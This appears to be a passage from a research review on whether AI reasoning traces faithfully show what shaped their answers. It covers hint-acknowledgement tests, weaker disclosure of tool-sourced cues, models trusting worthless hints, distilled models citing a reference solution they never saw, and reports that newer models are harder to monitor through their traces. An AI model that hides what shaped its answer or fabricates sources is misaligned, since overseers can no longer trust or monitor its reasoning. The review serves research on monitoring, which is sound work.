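Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate varied with the kind of hint and with the model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but had no clear relationship to model size.

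| What the hint told the model about a wrong answer | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test. The increase doesn't show that traces have become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model. The scoring method alone makes a large difference. A second method, which looked for key phrases before asking three AI judges about unclear cases, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave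 68.3% and 98.9%.

Young also searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but final answers are usually short summaries, so they may leave the hint out for brevity. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

Agents often get information from tools, and models' reasoning traces seem to reveal less about the influence of information from that source. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the trace included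 an explicit decision to tailor the answer. Such decisions appeared less often in all 15 models' traces when the evidence came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Some of those answers may have matched the user's preference by chance, since each question had two sides and between 43% and 58% of answers took the side the user preferred. If the preference had no effect on an answer, there was no influence to disclose in the trace. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the evidence. Chance can't easily explain the gap between tools and messages, since answers matched at similar rates in both.

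### Following a dog's advice

The hint test counts only answers that switch, so its result depends partly on how probable the model's original answer was. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, instead measured how much a hint changes an answer's probability. They asked three small models the same multiple-choice questions up to 500 times each, with and without a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)."

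They measured the change in log-odds, which for an answer with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The average shift was roughly constant for answers with starting probabilities between 10% and 90%, although individual questions varied widely. For Qwen 3.5 2B, the dog's suggestion added 2.40 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 11. That would raise an answer from 10% to 55%, or from 50% to 92%. Checking for changed answers would often miss the increase from 50% to 92%, because the model might well have given that answer anyway.

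The next table gives average shifts by source. The declared-accuracy tests used 200 questions per model and the other tests used 800, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Source of the suggestion | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|
| A professor | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| A dog | 2.40 | 2.08 |
| A predictor that is right 25% of the time | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| A predictor that is right 0% of the time | 2.00 | 1.72 |
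| A malicious actor trying to mislead the model | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A professor who thinks the answer is *not* this one | −3.1 | −1.5 |

With four choices, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its suggestion should have no effect. If a predictor is never right, the models should rule out its answer. Both models moved toward the suggested answer in each case. They could move away from an answer when a professor rejected it, so they weren't just favouring any option the prompt mentioned.

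The models sometimes acknowledged the dog. One Qwen trace includes "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Such a trace would pass the hint test, so a faithful trace can still contain bad reasoning.

### What rewarding hint-following does to answers without hints

Guo and colleagues suggest that this behaviour could come from training that rewards models for following hints. To study how, they split a trained model's response to a hint, Δ, into three parts:

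Δ = A + B − C.

A is the effect of the hint on the suggested answer's log-odds before training. B is how much training raises the answer's log-odds when the hint is present, and C is how much it raises them when the hint is absent. The invented example below shows one answer's log-odds, with probabilities in brackets.

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.0 (27%) | 0.0 (50%) |
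| After training | −0.4 (40%) | 1.5 (82%) |

Here A is 1.0, B is 1.5 and C is 0.6. The trained model's response to the hint is 1.0 + 1.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, the difference between the two numbers in the bottom row. If the suggested answer is right, a trainer who uses hints to teach wants a large C, because C is the improvement that remains without the hint. A large B with a C near zero would mean that the model depends on the hint.

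To measure all three parts, Guo and colleagues trained a very small model on 800 artificial questions with four possible answers each. They first taught it to treat one source of hints as informative and another as worthless. They then rewarded it equally for following either source, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The worthless source gained considerable influence over the model, though the informative one kept more.

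The model's answers without hints also changed substantially, even though every question in this stage of training had a hint. Methods such as HiLL rely on the same kind of transfer, from training with hints to answering without them, to teach.

But spillover doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned. For every question, Guo and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing each of the four answers when a hint suggested it. The rewards therefore didn't favour the right answer, and the experiment doesn't show that the unhinted answers improved. HiLL's rewards do depend on correct answers, but if its hints are almost always sound, a model could earn many of the same rewards by trusting whatever hint it is given. A trainer could check for this by measuring how much wrong hints shift the model's answers before and after training.

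The experiment is also weak evidence about where real models' trust in dogs comes from. Guo and colleagues ran each of two versions of the training once, and they chose which point in the training to analyse because the results there resembled those of the language models. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

### Citing a solution that isn't there

A student in self-distillation can learn to write steps whose justification was in a hint that only its teacher saw. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, found an unusually clear case after training a model with OPSD, in which the teacher sees a full solution. (This is a different group from the developers of InT.)

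In one example, the problem asks whether the average of a sample of prices is within $1 of the average of all the prices. The trained model's prompt contains no reference solution, but the model writes that the "reference solution" uses nine values, so it assumes a sample of nine. Later it writes that the reference solution's answer is "No", which contradicts the model's own calculation, and it starts to re-examine its work. Such citations became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

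Averaging over the hints that the teacher might have seen could teach the student to cite a reference solution it doesn't have and make up its contents. The solutions differ from problem to problem, so their contents partly cancel out in the average. But every teacher prompt contains some reference solution, so the tendency to mention one remains.

Even a weak tendency to mention a reference solution would often be visible in a long trace. A model with a 1% chance of doing so at the start of each sentence would do it at least once in 63% of traces with 100 sentences.

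Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation. Each training example pulls the student toward one particular solution. These pulls average to zero across the possible solutions, but training uses one small batch at a time, and they argue that the errors accumulate until the model associates problems with the solutions it was never shown. Citations rose in every version of the training. Consistent with this explanation, they were most frequent when the student learned only the teacher's most likely token, which depends heavily on the hint, and least frequent when training adjusted only the student's own most likely token.

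Their alternative, RLSD, reinforces an attempt if its answer is correct and discourages it otherwise. The teacher affects only how strongly the update applies to each token. RLSD averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks that combine images and text, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.5% for OPSD and 51.5% before training. The comparison with OPSD changes the teacher's information as well as the training method, because RLSD's teacher was given only the final answer, while OPSD's was given a full reasoning trace and so had much more to cite.

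Other results suggest that false citations are not inevitable. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tested its model on TauBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and found no increase during training in traces that leaked privileged information. OPSD and SDPO scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks, which *CEPO* (2026) attributes to leakage, but lower scores alone don't show that a model is relying on absent information.

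Trainers can remove the obvious signs that a model used a hint. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a model writes research ideas for its own training while it can see an answer key. With a simple prompt, the model referred to the key in all of its outputs. Reducing the key to single keywords eliminated these references but left the model too little information to write good ideas.

Removing the phrase "reference solution" may not remove the solution's influence. *Leaky Students* (2026) found that reference answers shown only to the teacher detectably affect the student's traces. A search for telltale phrases can therefore miss a hint's effect. That effect could reflect knowledge the student has properly learned, so it isn't evidence that a trace is unfaithful.

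### Doubt that no longer means anything

Hinted teachers also use far fewer uncertainty words. Students trained on their responses may learn what Kim and colleagues describe as a style that assumes information the student doesn't have. Besides lowering accuracy, this could make the trace less useful for judging when the model is likely to be wrong.

A model's traces can become more confident and remain faithful if the model has also become more reliable. They become misleading when their confidence no longer matches the model's reliability. Suppose that before training, attempts containing "maybe" or "check" fail 60% of the time and the others 20% of the time, so a reader can use those words as a warning. If both groups fail 40% of the time after training, the words no longer help the reader predict failure, even if the model uses them as often as before.

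Kaur and colleagues found that how often their models used uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens changed only slightly, but this count doesn't show whether the words still appeared in the right places. A trainer could find out by measuring, before and after training, how well expressed doubt predicts failure on new problems. This would also test faithfulness in the sense used by *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, since it measures whether the trace helps an observer predict what the model will do.

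### A tutor's idea in the model's own words

SPLICE's training traces are a misleading record of how a solution was reached, because they present the tutor's hints as the demonstrator's own thoughts and leave out the failed attempts. A solution that took many rounds of help can look like the work of one model that kept generating good questions on its own.

The student's later traces are not necessarily misleading. There is no tutor at test time, so if the student writes a useful question and then answers it, a reader can treat the idea as the student's own. The trace may be misleading if the student has learned to write the question but doesn't use it to reach its answer.

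Mahdavi and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, the student gave each token of its self-hints an average probability of about 94%, so these passages had become close to a stock phrase. The tutor's actual hints remained much less predictable. The student seems to have learned the habit of stopping to write a question more than it learned particular ideas from the tutor. But the student was more uncertain just after a self-hint, which is more likely if the phrase prompted it to explore than if the phrase was a meaningless habit. However, the student may simply write these phrases where it was already uncertain.

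### Why a trained trace can still be faithful

Some kinds of correction may improve a trace by making the reward depend on it. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, software generated artificial mathematics problems from a known network of quantities, so it could check every step of a solution. The researchers rewarded a small model according to

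reward = α · (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · (share of steps that are right).

With α = 0.2, a right answer with only six of ten steps correct earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. It would earn 1 if the reward depended on the answer alone. A stricter version gives no reward unless every step is right.

Rewarding correct steps raised the model's success rate by 4–5% on problems that needed more operations than any in its training. The model also made fewer structural errors, such as leaving out a quantity that the answer depended on. The test counted an attempt as successful only if its steps were also correct, so part of the improvement is in what the model was directly rewarded for, although it improved on harder problems than it had practised.

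The researchers call this better "reasoning fidelity", but they measured whether the written steps match a correct solution. A model could write every step correctly and still have reached its answer another way. Step rewards also need a reliable way to check steps, and comparing them with one reference solution would penalise a valid alternative. *CRoS* more directly targets whether the trace influences the answer. It rewards a model according to how scrambled traces affect its answers, and reports that this improves accuracy and faithfulness.

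*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* similarly reports that answers depended more on the trace when problems required more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason. Hints are most useful on problems that a model can barely solve, where it probably needs its trace. They may harm faithfulness more on easy problems, where a model can learn to write the expected steps around an answer it already has.

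### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

The best way to test whether a model used its reasoning trace to reach its answer is to edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. The effect on the answers varied considerably between tasks, so a single faithfulness score for a model can hide large differences.

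For a model trained with hints, a researcher could pause an attempt when the model writes a learned cue, such as one of SPLICE's self-hints, edit the cue, and have the model continue many times from both the original and edited versions. The success rates below are invented.

| Text at the cue | If the cue does real work | If the cue is only for show |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 40% |
| Deleted, with similar sentences blocked | 25% | 40% |
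| An irrelevant sentence of the same length | 25% | 40% |
| The same cue, pointing to a useless approach | 15% | 40% |

The irrelevant sentence controls for the effect of interruption, since any interruption might help or harm the model. If it worked as well as the original cue, the benefit would come from the interruption rather than the question. Blocking similar sentences prevents the model from writing the cue again. A result like the one in the last column would still need careful interpretation, because the model might have put the same information elsewhere in its trace.

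The same method would work on false citations. In the example about prices, a researcher could change the imaginary reference solution's "No" to "Yes" and let the model continue. If its final answer followed the change, the citation would have affected the answer despite being false, whereas an unchanged answer would mean the citation had no effect.

Evidence from editing traces comes mainly from models that weren't trained with hints. In *Self-Correction Bench*, inserting "Wait" after a mistake made DeepSeek-V3 correct far more of its errors. Kim and colleagues cite related work in which removing such words from the traces of strong reasoning models significantly lowered performance. A short cue can therefore affect a model's answer, but these results don't show that cues learned from a tutor do. The evidence for SPLICE is still only a pattern in finished traces. Editing the student's traces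 would show whether it uses the self-hints it writes.

Tests that edit a model's reasoning trace may become harder to interpret as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its traces, and that the model can complete many more tasks with no trace. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's traces remained legible and informative. If a model can solve a problem without a trace, editing the trace will have little effect on its answer, whether or not it was trained with hints. A fair test of the effect of hints would use problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and compare it with the same model trained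 without hints.

These experiments require researchers to see the full trace and restart the model from an edited version, so outsiders can run them on open models but not on most commercial ones. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to raw traces. They acknowledge that developers have a legitimate reason to hesitate, since competitors could use the traces to train their own models.
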